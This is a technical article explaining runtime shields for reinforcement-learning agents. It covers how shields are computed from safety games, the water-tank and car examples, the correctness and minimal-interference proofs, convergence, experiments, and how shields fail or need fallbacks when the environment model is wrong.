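# Runtime shields from safety games: what they guarantee for learned agents, and what fails when the environment model is wrong

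## What a safety game is and how its solution becomes a shield

A runtime shield is a fixed program that sits between a learned policy and its environment and blocks every action that could lead to an unsafe state. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a program finds this rule by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward, and the program adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward. The policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do in every situation.

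Trial and error is a poor fit for cars and aircraft because the agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Penalizing each crash makes crashes rarer, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe action, even after training. A shield filters the policy's output without changing the policy. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a specification, which formally states which sequences of events count as safe, and an environment model, which describes what the environment may do. Neither refers to the neural network, so the shield's safety proof covers any policy, including an untrained one. The proof holds only if the real environment does nothing the model rules out.

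### What a specification can demand

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The lights must meet three requirements: the two roads never have green at the same time, both lights are red if an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

All three are safety properties, which informally means that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety property over infinite sequences of events. Every sequence that violates the property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can repair the violation, so someone with a log of the lights could point to the line where it happened. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is instead a liveness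 property. No finite log can refute it, because the drone might still arrive later. Adding a deadline of 30 minutes turns it into a safety property.

The third traffic-light rule needs memory, because whether the farm road may get a green light now depends on what the lights showed a moment ago. Bloem and colleagues track this with a small automaton that has states for "highway green", "farm road green" and "both red", plus an error state for everything forbidden. Pairing the automaton's state with the state of the world gives a larger model in which the whole specification is a set of states never to enter. This works for any safety property that a finite automaton can track, so the rest of the method only has to deal with unsafe states.

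### The game and its backward solution

A safety game is played between an agent and an environment on a graph of states, and the agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. In each of infinitely many rounds, the agent picks an action, the environment picks a reply that the model allows, and the two choices determine the next state. The environment has no goals, but treating it as an opponent means that any guarantee must hold for every sequence of replies the model allows.

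The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the modelled environment does. The way to find it is to work out the complement, the dangerous states, going backwards from the unsafe ones:

- D₀ is the set of unsafe states.
- Dₖ₊₁ is Dₖ together with every state in which each agent action has some environment reply that leads into Dₖ.
- When a round adds nothing, stop. The winning region W is everything outside the final set.

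W contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. If a state is in W, the computation never added it to the dangerous set, so at least one action there has no reply leading into that set. The agent can play that action, land in W again, and repeat this indefinitely. If the computation added a state in round k, then whatever the agent does there, some reply leads to a state added earlier, and after at most k such replies the play reaches an unsafe state. If the starting state lies outside W, no shield can guarantee safety, and the engineers have to weaken the specification or change the system.

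The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph because it examines each edge at most once. For each state, the program counts the agent's actions that the environment cannot yet answer by moving to a dangerous state. When a state joins the dangerous set, the program checks the edges leading into it and lowers the affected counts. A state whose count reaches zero joins the set too. For the environment, this is a reachability game, in which a player tries to force play into a target set. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for such games the most fundamental result in the book.

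The time needed to solve a safety game is linear in the size of its graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, give the example of a workcell of ten machines with five states each, which has about 10 million joint states. The usual remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, a drone's collision model can omit the temperature or the delivery address. Könighofer and colleagues report that, with such pruning, current methods handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

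### A car near an edge

The following example illustrates these ideas and is small enough to solve by hand. A car is d cells from an edge and has speed v, a whole number from 0 to 3. In each step, the car first changes its speed by at most one. It then moves v cells, where v is now the new speed, or v+1 cells if wind pushes it. At speed 0, it stays put even in wind. A state is unsafe when d is 0 or less.

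Braking is always the car's safest action, so it is enough to check when braking fails.

The first round removes v=2 with d up to 2, because a car that brakes from 2 to 1 can still move 2 cells and go over the edge. It also removes v=3 with d up to 3, because a car that brakes from 3 to 2 can still move 3 cells. It removes no states with v=1, because the car can brake to a standstill without going over the edge.

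The second round removes the states from which the environment can force the car into a state removed in the first round. At d=5 with v=3, the car can brake to v=2, but if the wind pushes, it lands at d=2 with v=2, which the first round removed. At d=4 with v=3, braking takes it to d=1 or d=2 with v=2, and both were removed, so the wind makes no difference. The second round therefore removes v=3 at d=4 and d=5. It keeps v=3 at d=6, where braking takes the car to d=3 with v=2 at worst. Braking again leaves it at d=1 or more with v=1, and from there it can stop.

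A third round adds nothing. The winning region contains the states where d is at least 1 for v=0 and v=1, at least 3 for v=2, and at least 6 for v=3. Only seven states outside this region are not already unsafe.

The shield follows directly. It permits an action if every reply in the model leads to a state in W:

permitted(s) = { a : for every reply e, next(s, a, e) is in W }

In this game the answer depends only on the distance and on the speed that the car is about to adopt.

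| New speed | Furthest it can move | Distance it must have left | Permitted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | d ≥ 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | d ≥ 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | d ≥ 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | d ≥ 10 |

From d=6 with v=2, holding speed takes the car to d=4 or d=3 with v=2, and braking takes it to d=5 or d=4 with v=1. All four states are in W, so the shield allows both actions. The shield blocks accelerating, which would take the car to d=3 or d=2 with v=3.

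A simpler safety check that only tested whether the next move could carry the car over the edge would have allowed the acceleration, since the car still has two or three cells left afterwards. But at v=3 and d=2, the car goes over on the next step even if it brakes in still air, and at d=3 one gust is enough to push it over. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, an earlier survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), makes the same criticism of classical runtime enforcement, which can act too late for a system with momentum because it steps in only when the observed sequence of events is about to break the rules.

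A safety guarantee does not ensure progress. In the example, a car that stands still at d=1 forever satisfies the specification, so any progress has to come from the policy.

### Before or after the choice

Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. At d=6 with v=2, a pre-shield would offer "hold" and "brake". A post-shield would allow either of those and replace "accelerate" with one of them. Both keep the car in W, so they give the same safety guarantee, but they affect learning differently.

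With a pre-shield, the learning algorithm still makes the final choice, so it can pick the permitted action with the best expected reward. But the algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several common algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do, but a pre-shield can be hard to add to others.

A post-shield works with almost any agent. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this includes a finished policy that nobody will train further, and that the agent needs no information about the shield. During training, however, the algorithm needs a rule for assigning rewards when the shield overrides an action. If the agent chose "accelerate" and the shield executed "hold" instead, the algorithm can credit the reward to both actions, but the finished policy may then contain many unsafe choices that the shield has to replace.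 Or it can penalize "accelerate", which trains the agent to avoid that action but does not guarantee that it will. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing which safe action to substitute. At d=6, "hold" is closer to what the policy chose, but it leaves the car at d=4 or d=3 with v=2, where braking is the only permitted action, so another intervention is likely on the next step. Braking at once leaves more room. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) turns this intuition into a rule by scoring each state by the length of the shortest path from it to an unsafe state, then substituting the action that leads to the highest score. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions and the shield take the first safe one.

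### Who moves first

In the car game, the agent moves before the wind. Könighofer and colleagues use the same order in their 2025 games. Bloem and colleagues, and later Alshiekh and colleagues, let the environment move first so that the shield can use the latest input when it responds. The order changes what the shield may permit. If the agent moves first, a state is dangerous when every action has a reply that makes the agent lose. If the environment moves first, a state is dangerous only when a single environment move defeats every action. This condition is harder to meet, so letting the environment move first never produces more dangerous states and can produce fewer.

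Suppose a branch is about to fall on either the left or the right lane of a road. A driver who sees where it is falling can always win by taking the other lane, but one who has to pick a lane beforehand can lose in either. For the car near the edge, the winning region is the same whether or not the car knows the wind before it acts, because braking is safest with or without wind. The allowed actions differ, however. At d=5 with v=2, a car that knows the air is still can hold its speed and reach d=3 safely, while a car that has to choose without knowing can only brake.

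The order of moves in the model has to match the order in which information arrives. Otherwise, the shield permits actions based on sensor readings it does not yet have. Real sensors and networks usually lag by more than one move, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues built shields for that case. Their game assumes a worst-case delay of a fixed number of steps, so the shield must decide whether to allow an action knowing only an old state and the actions issued since. Any state from which the agent loses under a short delay is also losing under a longer one, so their algorithm can discard losing states as it considers longer delays.

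They tested the shield in CARLA, a driving simulator, with half-second time steps. In one scenario, two cars approached an uncontrolled intersection. With distance measured in steps of 2 metres and speed in steps of 1 metre per second, each car has 1,071 possible combinations of the two, and the pair has about 1.15 million. As the delay grew, the shield braked earlier and for longer. It also switched on and off several times in one run, because it guarded against worst-case driving by the other car that mostly did not happen. It avoided every collision in the tests, which varied the cars' positions and speeds. In a second scenario, with pedestrians, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

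### Probabilities, and replies outside the model

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. For example, wind might push the car in one step out of ten. The safety game drops the probabilities and lets the opponent choose any of the possible next states.

A gust that comes once in a thousand steps then restricts the car exactly as much as one that comes every other step. This makes the guarantee absolute but can make the shield very cautious, so some later shields block only actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The guarantee also depends entirely on which replies the model lists as possible, because it does not cover any that the modeller left out.

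A real environment is conforming if the model allows everything it does, and a model violation is an event that the model rules out. The car's model allows wind to add one cell, but suppose a gust adds two. At d=3 with v=2, the shield correctly applies the game's solution and permits only braking, but the car brakes to speed 1, moves three cells and goes over the edge. At d=6 with v=3, the car survives the same gust. It brakes to speed 2, moves four cells and ends up at d=2 with v=2, which is outside the winning region, so the list of permitted actions is empty. The designers need to have chosen a fallback action for this case, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking or landing. If the car brakes again and the air is still, it rolls one cell to d=1 with v=1 and is back in the winning region. If the wind instead adds one cell, which the model allows, the car goes over the edge.

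Rounding continuous motion to discrete states can have the same effect as a gust. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately overstated the car's acceleration and understated its braking power in their model to allow for this rounding error. In the pedestrian scenario, the car still occasionally reached states with no permitted action. It never violated the specification in that scenario, but the proof did not apply while it was in those states.

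### From factories to learned agents

The underlying idea predates its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems such as production lines, in which events happen one at a time and not always predictably. They divided events into controllable ones, which an outside supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. The supervisor can disable controllable events but cannot force any event to happen, and it should disable as few as the specification permits. A pre-shield restricts an agent's actions in much the same way.

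Computer scientists meanwhile developed reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a logical specification. Researchers in reactive synthesis and supervisory control worked largely separately on closely related problems. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) sets out the formal connection between the two fields.

The word "shield" comes from research on synthesis. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues were concerned with circuits too complex to verify and components bought from another company without their source code. Writing a complete specification for such a circuit can be as hard as building it, so they proposed specifying only a handful of critical properties and attaching a small component to correct the circuit's outputs. Earlier enforcement methods halted the program or delayed its actions until they had proved harmless.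 A circuit allows neither, so the shield has to correct a wrong output in the same time step, without knowing what comes next. It should also change as little as possible, since the circuit presumably does many useful things that nobody wrote down. This design also means that a certifier needs to examine only the shield.

All of these reasons apply at least as well to a neural network, and Alshiekh and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning in a paper formally published in 2018. They called the two arrangements "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding. Bloem and colleagues could build a hardware shield from the list of properties alone, but Alshiekh and colleagues also needed a model of the environment. For example, a rule that a car must never cross an edge does not specify the car's stopping distance, so the shield's designers have to supply it in the model.

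## The water tank: what the 2018 construction proves

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction with a hot-water storage tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and nobody knows exactly how its energy use depends on how full the tank is. A learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve, trying to run the tank with as little energy as possible. It has to learn about the energy use by experiment, but an engineer can write down the limits of the plumbing beforehand.

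The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and a closed one lets in nothing. Whether the valve is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres in a second with the valve open, and falls by 0 to 1 litre in a second with it closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

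### The rules as a formula and as an automaton

The paper states these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of time steps. Here one step is one second. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", so XX looks two steps ahead:

```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
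```

The first two lines keep the tank from running dry or overflowing. The third requires the valve to stay closed for at least three seconds once it closes. If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

A standard translation turns such a formula into a safety automaton. For the tank, the automaton has six states besides its error state. Three represent a valve that has been open for one second, two seconds, or at least three seconds, and the other three represent a valve that has been closed for those same times. The valve may switch only after at least three seconds in its current setting. The automaton also treats a level below 1 litre or above 99 litres as an error, so it is stricter than the formula by one litre at each end.

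Six states are very few. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture that reworks the tank example, Alechina and Logan warn that the automaton can grow double-exponentially with the length of the formula, and the shield grows with it. The tank's holding rule is far from that worst case, since a holding time of one minute would need 120 states.

### How the game gets its 602 states

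The environment model is a second automaton with 100 states, one for each one-litre band of water level from 0–1 to 99–100. With the valve open, the level can stay in its band or rise by one or two bands. With the valve closed, it can stay in its band or fall by one. Any other change violates the model and sends this automaton to its own error state.

The paper's text lists only three possible readings of the water level: below 1 litre, 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. These are enough to detect a violation but not to prevent one, because any reading outside 1 to 99 litres is already a violation. The figure of the environment model instead uses one-litre readings, which the shield needs to act in time.

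The size of the game fits this reading. Pairing six specification states with 100 level bands gives 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all specification violations into one error state and all model violations into one "paradise state", which brings the total to 602.

The agent wins automatically in the paradise state. Without this rule, the environment could win the game by violating the model, for example by making the level jump from 50 litres to 100, and no shield would exist. Alechina and Logan call this rule a "debatable choice", because it places no requirements on the shield after a real model violation.

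The order of moves in the tank example also differs slightly from the paper's general definition, which has the environment move first. The tank's model pairs each valve setting with the resulting level, so the agent has to set the valve before it sees that level. Alechina and Logan define the game with the agent moving first, which fits the example better.

### Where the thresholds come from

Suppose the tank holds 3 litres and the valve has been open long enough that it may close. Once closed, it must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank can lose a litre each second. The level could then fall to 0, below the safe minimum of 1 litre. It might not fall at all if nobody draws water, but the shield has to account for every outflow in the model, so it blocks closing. At 4 litres, the worst case is 4 − 3×1 = 1 litre, which is still safe, so the shield permits closing.

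The upper threshold works the same way. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so a tank at 93 litres reaches 93 + 3×2 = 99. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

The paper gives these two thresholds, and the same arithmetic gives two more for a valve that keeps its setting:

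| Valve for the last three seconds or more | Agent's choice | Permitted at | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open it | 93 litres or less | 93 + 3×2 = 99 |
| Closed | Leave it closed | 2 litres or more | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Open | Close it | 4 litres or more | 4 − 3×1 = 1 |
| Open | Leave it open | 97 litres or less | 97 + 2 = 99 |

The shield lets a closed valve stay closed until the water level is below 2 litres. Once the valve has opened, it has to stay open until the level is back up to 4 litres.

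Most of the 602 states are in the winning region. The exceptions are states near a limit where the holding rule stops the agent from switching the valve in time. For example, if the valve has been open for only one second when the level is 96 litres, it has to stay open for two more, which could bring the level to 100. The shield prevents the tank from reaching this state by not letting the valve open above 93 litres.

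### What the proofs assume

Alshiekh and colleagues list three conditions under the heading "Assumption 1":

- The environment behaves as an MDP.
- The engineers have built an environment model that allows every sequence of events that can occur in this MDP. In other words, the environment is conforming.
- The learning algorithm accepts the shield's state as an input, together with the state of the environment.

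The safety proof relies on the second condition, while the third matters only for learning. The engineers do not need to know the probabilities, and the real system may have infinitely many states even though the model is finite. Many tanks therefore conform to the same model, such as a tank whose inflow is always 1.5 litres per second and a tank whose outflow peaks every morning.

The paper calls the need for a model the method's main downside, but argues that it is unavoidable because, if the safe actions depend on the environment's state, something has to specify which actions are safe in which states. Later researchers have tried to relax this requirement. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), for instance, reuses the water tank as one of seven benchmarks for settings where the agent's designers cannot look inside the environment.

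### Why no violation can occur

The first result is correctness. In any conforming environment, the shielded system never violates the specification, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The 2017 version of the paper proves this for a pre-shield, and the version published in 2018 adapts the proof to a post-shield. The argument has five steps:

1. The game starts in the winning region W.
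2. From every state in W, at least one action keeps the game in W whatever the modelled environment does. The shield permits exactly these actions, so the agent always has a choice and the game never leaves W.
3. W contains only states that count as safe in the game. In each of them, either the specification automaton has not reached its error state, or the model automaton has reached its own.
4. In a conforming environment, the model automaton never reaches its error state, by definition.
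5. The specification automaton therefore never reaches its error state either, so no violation occurs.

### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

The second result, minimal interference, means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, the action would carry a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. A shield that kept the valve closed whenever the level was above 50 litres could also prevent overflows, but it would fail this condition because it would block many harmless actions.

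1. Suppose the shield blocks an action. The action must then lead outside W, so the environment in the game can bring about a violation whatever the agent does next, using only moves that the model allows.
2. Because the specification is a safety property, this violation happens after a finite number of steps.
3. Now construct another environment from the same model. At each step, it picks at random among all the moves that the model allows, with equal probability. Every finite sequence of allowed moves then has some chance of happening.
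4. In this environment, the blocked action leads to a violation with a probability above zero, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.
5. The constructed environment conforms to the model and could have produced everything observed so far. A shield that has to be correct in all conforming environments therefore has to block the action.

In the constructed environment for the tank, the level would either stay in its band or fall by one band, with equal probability, during each second the valve is closed. If the valve closed at 3 litres, the level would drop below 1 litre within three seconds with probability 1/8. The agent could reopen the valve early, but that would break the holding rule.

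The shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model. Consider a tank whose inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second. Opening its valve at 94 litres would be harmless, since the level could reach only 98.5. The shield still blocks this action because the model allows inflow of up to 2 litres per second. The shield does not learn, so it would keep blocking the action even after a year of readings that never exceeded 1.5. To give the agent more freedom, an engineer has to narrow the model, and the proof then no longer covers tanks with the faster inflow.

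### What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

The safety proof covers any policy, so it holds from the start of training, when the agent acts almost at random, through to deployment. Even a policy trained to cause a flood could not make a tank that conforms to the model overflow, though it could switch the valve every three seconds and hold the water at whatever level wastes the most energy. The guarantee requires that every valve command pass through the shield and that the policy cannot change the shield or the readings the shield receives.

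The guarantee covers only harms that the specification rules out. The tank's formula does not include temperature, so the shield would let an agent run in cold water until the whole tank was lukewarm. The guarantee also leaves out effects outside the modelled state, which contains only the water level and the recent valve settings. If opening the valve lowered the water pressure in the rest of the building, the game would not represent this, and a rule about pressure would be useless until the engineers added pressure to the model.

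The shield also leaves the agent to find an efficient way to run the tank. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can sometimes secure a liveness property indirectly, by keeping the agent out of states from which it cannot succeed. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery before reaching its destination. The drone is then guaranteed to arrive only if the agent meets a further condition, such as continuing to try random actions from time to time. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead includes liveness goals in the specification used to compute the shield.

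A shield also cannot prevent perception errors. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that misclassifies an object. In the tank, the equivalent would be a gauge stuck at 50 litres. The model allows the level to stay the same in any second, with the valve open or closed, so the stuck readings would look normal. The shield would let the agent keep the valve open while the real tank overflowed, even though the proof would still hold for the readings.

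### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, come with a proof that they eventually find an optimal policy. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. A shield changes what happens when the agent picks certain actions, so it could in principle invalidate such a proof.

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield does not stop a learning algorithm from converging. They treat the environment and the shield as a single larger MDP, in which each state combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. With a pre-shield, the larger MDP lacks the blocked actions. With a post-shield, the blocked actions remain, but each has the effect of the action the shield substitutes for it. Both are ordinary MDPs, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on them too.

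The policy it finds is the best one the shield allows, but it may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield. If the heater were cheapest to run at 99.5 litres, the shielded agent would have to keep the water at a lower level.

The argument works only if the shield stays fixed. When a post-shield picks randomly among several substitutes, the probabilities must not change over time, or the larger system would not be an MDP. The agent also needs to see the shield's state. Suppose the tank is at 50 litres with the valve open and the agent chooses "close". The valve closes if it has been open for three seconds, and otherwise stays open. An agent that sees only the level and the current valve setting cannot tell these cases apart, so the same action seems to have inconsistent effects. This extra input is unnecessary when the rules concern only the current state and the observation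 also determines the state of the model.

*RECREG* (2026) relaxes the requirement of a fixed shield. It proves convergence for a form of Q-learning in which judgements about which actions are safe may be wrong at first and change during training. A wrong judgement distorts an update by a limited amount. As the errors die out, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the values they would have under correct judgements. This result does not guarantee the agent's safety while the judgements are still wrong.

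All of these results show that guarantees the learning algorithm already has still hold when a shield is added. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, have no general convergence proof even without a shield.

### The experiments

The 2017 version of the paper tests shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. All reported shield computation times were 2 seconds or less on a desktop computer.

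| Domain | What the shield enforced | Time to compute | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid world | No crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No negative rewards, faster learning |
| 15×9 grid world with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | No negative rewards; one variant found the optimal path |
| Driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
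| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface early without divers | Not reported | No violations, similar score |
| Water tank | Level limits and three-second rule | Under 1 s | Optimal policy, reached sooner |

The absence of violations adds little evidence, because the grid-world models were exact and the proof therefore already implied that the shielded robot would never crash. Exact models are easy to get when the environment is a program, but a physical tank has no source code from which to generate one. For grid worlds, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model with one function call, so the user doesn't have to look at it.

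In the 9×9 grid world experiment, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order. Alshiekh and colleagues compared a shielded agent with two unshielded ones, one of which received especially large penalties for unsafe actions. The large penalties did not speed up learning, and the agent that received them never reached the maximum reward that the other two reached.

The shielded agent in that comparison ranked three actions at each step. Ranking speeds up learning because the agent can update its estimates for every action the shield rejects as well as the one it executes. If the shield rejects all three, the agent executes a different action and makes four updates in that step.

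In the larger grid world, ranking also affected the final policy. The agent found the optimal path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for the rejected ones. With a single action per step, or with penalties, it settled on a worse path. This is consistent with the convergence result, because that result applies to unlimited training and the learning curves cover about 100 episodes. The paper doesn't state how many training runs each curve represents, so the reliability of these differences is hard to judge.

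The driving task shows how little information a shield may need. The car moved 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel arena and could turn at most 7.5 degrees per step. A deep Q-network steered using the car's position and heading. The shield received only a signal for each side of the car that was within 60 pixels of a wall. At that speed and turning rate, a full circle is about 46 pixels across, so 60 pixels leave room to turn away. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

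In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that collects divers and has to surface for oxygen. The agent received only the screen images, but the shield's inputs, such as depth, remaining oxygen and number of divers, came directly from the simulator's internal state. The experiment therefore did not test whether a shield could work from the same images as the agent. The shield prevented all violations of the two rules but did not improve the score.

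The 2018 version replaces Seaquest with a 5-by-18-cell maze modelled on Pac-Man, in which the agent must visit every cell without running into a ghost. The shield took less than 7 seconds to compute, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

In the water tank, the researchers gave the energy costs several local minima, so an agent could get stuck at a water level with a lower cost than its neighbours but not the lowest overall. They trained agents with Q-learning and with SARSA, a related algorithm that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. All the agents found an optimal policy, with or without a shield, but the shielded ones needed far fewer episodes. Könighofer and colleagues caution that shields can also slow learning, because visits to unsafe states can help an agent generalize and learn what its task requires.

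## The same tank with a wrong inflow rate

Suppose the engineer took the inflow limit of 2 litres per second from a data sheet, but high water pressure at night pushes the real inflow to 3. The shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, because it calculates with 2. If nobody draws water during the three seconds the valve has to stay open, the level rises from 93 to 102 litres, which is more than the tank's capacity of 100.

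This flood does not contradict the correctness proof, which covers only conforming environments.

### After the first second

The shield detects the violation after one second. A rise from 93 to 96 litres crosses three of the model's one-litre bands, and the model allows at most two, so the model automaton enters its error state. Closing the valve at that moment would prevent an overflow. It would also break the three-second rule, but wear on the valve is less serious than a flood.

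The 2018 shield does not close the valve. The violation has put its game in the paradise state, where the agent has already won, so the shield now permits every action. The tank floods unless the agent closes the valve itself.

The paradise state has no exit, so the shield allows every action for the rest of the run. One second of fast inflow when the tank holds 50 litres also disables the shield completely, even though it only raises the level to 53 and is harmless in itself. An hour later, the agent could flood the tank with the ordinary inflow of 2 litres per second.

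An agent that has trained behind a shield may be badly prepared for this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the shield is removed. The researchers trained agents in six simulated grid worlds for 5,000 episodes each. Agents that never had a shield broke the safety rules in 3,153 episodes on average, while those that kept theirs never did. When the shield was switched off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, agents broke the rules in 1,867 episodes. Phasing it out reduced this to 27.

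Sometimes the shield detects the violation too late for anyone to act. If the valve has been open for at least three seconds, the shield allows it to stay open at 97 litres. A rise of 3 litres then fills the tank in the same second that the shield detects that the model is wrong.

With accurate readings, detection can't come later than that. The shield may miss a rise of 2.5 litres, because going from 50.2 to 52.7 crosses only two bands. But as long as no reading rises by more than two bands per second, the thresholds keep the level at or below 99 litres, so the undetected excess cannot add up to a flood.

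### Why a violation counts as a win

No shield could exist without this rule, which also follows from minimal interference. Under minimal interference, a shield can block an action only if the action is risky in some environment that fits both the model and the readings so far. After a jump from 93 to 96, no environment fits both, so the shield must allow every action.

The shield enforces an implication: if the environment conforms to the model, the specification holds. If the environment departs from the model, the implication is true whatever the system does. This is the standard form in reactive synthesis, and Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, argue that it requires too little. A system fails only if it breaks its guarantee while the environment keeps the assumption. Once the assumption fails, the implication does not distinguish a system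 that carries on sensibly from one that stops working.

Their example is a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a system that is correct in this sense may stop serving planes altogether. Responding a little more slowly, or ignoring the extra plane, would be better. A synthesis program may even exploit the freedom to behave in any way once the assumption fails, for instance to make the circuit smaller.

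A system can also satisfy the implication by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the owners a win, provided no player gets injured, and then injures one. In their formal example, the system must answer every request in the next step. The specification assumes that requests keep coming but that none repeats before an answer. By never answering, the system makes it impossible for the environment to satisfy both parts of the assumption, so it meets the specification.

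The shield's game rules out this trick, because the agent loses as soon as it breaks the specification while the model still holds. But a careless model can bring the problem back. Suppose the engineer has watched operators keep the level at or below 98 litres, and adds this to the model as if it were a physical limit of the tank. Any overflow now violates the model, which counts as a win for the agent, so the agent can no longer lose by letting the tank overflow. The shield would let the valve open at any level.

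Researchers have proposed checks for assumptions of this kind. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) singles out "ensurable" assumptions, which no controller strategy can falsify. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar test that swaps the roles of system and environment and checks whether the environment can keep the assumption true whatever the system does. In a tank whose level always rises while the valve is open, the 98-litre line would fail, because the agent could break it by leaving the valve open. In the tank here, it passes, because inflow and outflow could both be 1 litre per second, which would keep the level constant. A safer model would specify only how far the level can move in one second for each valve setting.

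### A fallback instead

Designers can still choose what the system does after a violation, even though the violation counts as a win. They can attach any behaviour to the paradise state without weakening the proof, because the proof doesn't cover what happens in that state. For the tank, the fallback could be to close the valve and call an operator.

Könighofer and colleagues define the fallback for states outside the winning region, but the paradise state, where the shield permits every action, lies inside it. A fallback triggered by leaving the winning region would therefore never start, so the trigger has to be the model automaton's error state instead. An unmodelled event can also have the opposite effect. The shield for the car near the edge used only the current distance and speed, and after an unmodelled gust it permitted no action at all.

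A shield can also ignore an unexpected jump and continue from the latest reading. If the level jumps from 50 to 53 litres, the shield keeps applying its thresholds. If it jumps from 93 to 96, the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, which could bring the level to 100 even at the normal rate, so this shield would need the fallback too.

Continuing in this way still relies on a number that the readings have just shown to be wrong. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that corrects the model instead. In one test case, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. A separate program compares each step with the model. If both conditions occur at once, it pauses the agent,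 and a second program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether any controller can still meet the guarantees. No controller can do so in this case, because the pump would have to be on and off at the same time, so the repair must also weaken a guarantee before the tool can build a new shield.

For the tank, the corresponding repair would change the inflow rate in the model from 2 to 3, and both level limits could stay the same. The new shield would permit opening at 90 litres or less, since 90 + 3×3 = 99. But the repair comes only after the first violation. With 96 litres in the tank and two seconds of holding time left, the new shield has no permitted action either, so the designers still need a fallback.

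### How many violations a strategy survives

Designers can also leave a margin. Opening the valve only at 90 litres or less would have prevented the flood, and a threshold of 92 would have helped if the inflow had been too fast for just one second. *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) introduced a way to calculate such margins for safety games. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended it to many other kinds of goals.

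They add "disturbance edges" to the game graph. Agent and environment play as before, but occasionally a disturbance overrides the agent's move and moves the play along one of these edges. The environment player does not control when this happens. If it did, it could cause a disturbance at every step, and the result would be the cautious shield for an inflow of 3. They compute how many disturbances the agent can survive, without assuming anything about how often disturbances occur.

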